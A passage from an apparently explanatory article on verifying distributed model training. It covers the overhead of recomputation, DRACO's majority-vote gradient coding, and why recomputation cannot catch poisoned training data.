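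This slows training. A language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer to train on a fast A100 chip and 374% longer on a smaller T4. At least two providers must do the same work, and with two, the total computing time is about 3.3 times that of ordinary training on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. A cryptographic proof of correct training would also protect the company, even with a single provider, but it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself. RepOps so far works only when each provider uses a single chip, whereas large models need many.

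### Repetition without a referee

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) also has several workers do the same calculation, but its server never repeats any of it. To tolerate s faulty workers, the simplest version divides the workers into groups of 2s + 1. Every worker in a group computes the same sum of gradients, and the server takes the majority answer from each group and adds these answers together.

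With 15 workers and s = 2, there are three groups of five. Even if both faulty workers are in the same group, the three healthy ones outvote them. Training then produces exactly the same model as it would without faults, which a median or trimmed mean can't guarantee. This approach is called *gradient coding* because it borrows from error-correcting codes.

Each worker in this example does five times as much work, yet the system is guaranteed to tolerate only two faulty workers out of 15. It could tolerate six if there were two in each group, but three in one group could corrupt the result. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that any scheme that recovers the exact sum despite s faulty workers must compute each gradient at least 2s + 1 times on average. Tolerating faults in nearly half of the workers would therefore require every worker to compute every gradient.

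DRACO still needs a healthy majority because its server only compares the workers' answers. A referee that repeated the first disputed operation would find that two healthy workers were right even if three others agreed on a false sum. DRACO's advantage is that its server does very little work and can correct errors in every round without stopping to settle disputes.

### Correct calculations on false data

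In Verde, the company supplies the data and the referee accepts it without checking. If the dataset labels every picture of a 7 as a 1, all the healthy data centres train the same bad model, and nobody disputes the result.

Recomputation protects against a worker that miscalculates, but not against data poisoning, because a referee repeating a hospital's calculation would still have to trust the diagnoses in its patient records. It also requires several parties to have the same data. This is easy to arrange when one company owns the dataset and rents the machines, but hospitals train models together because they can't share their patients' records.
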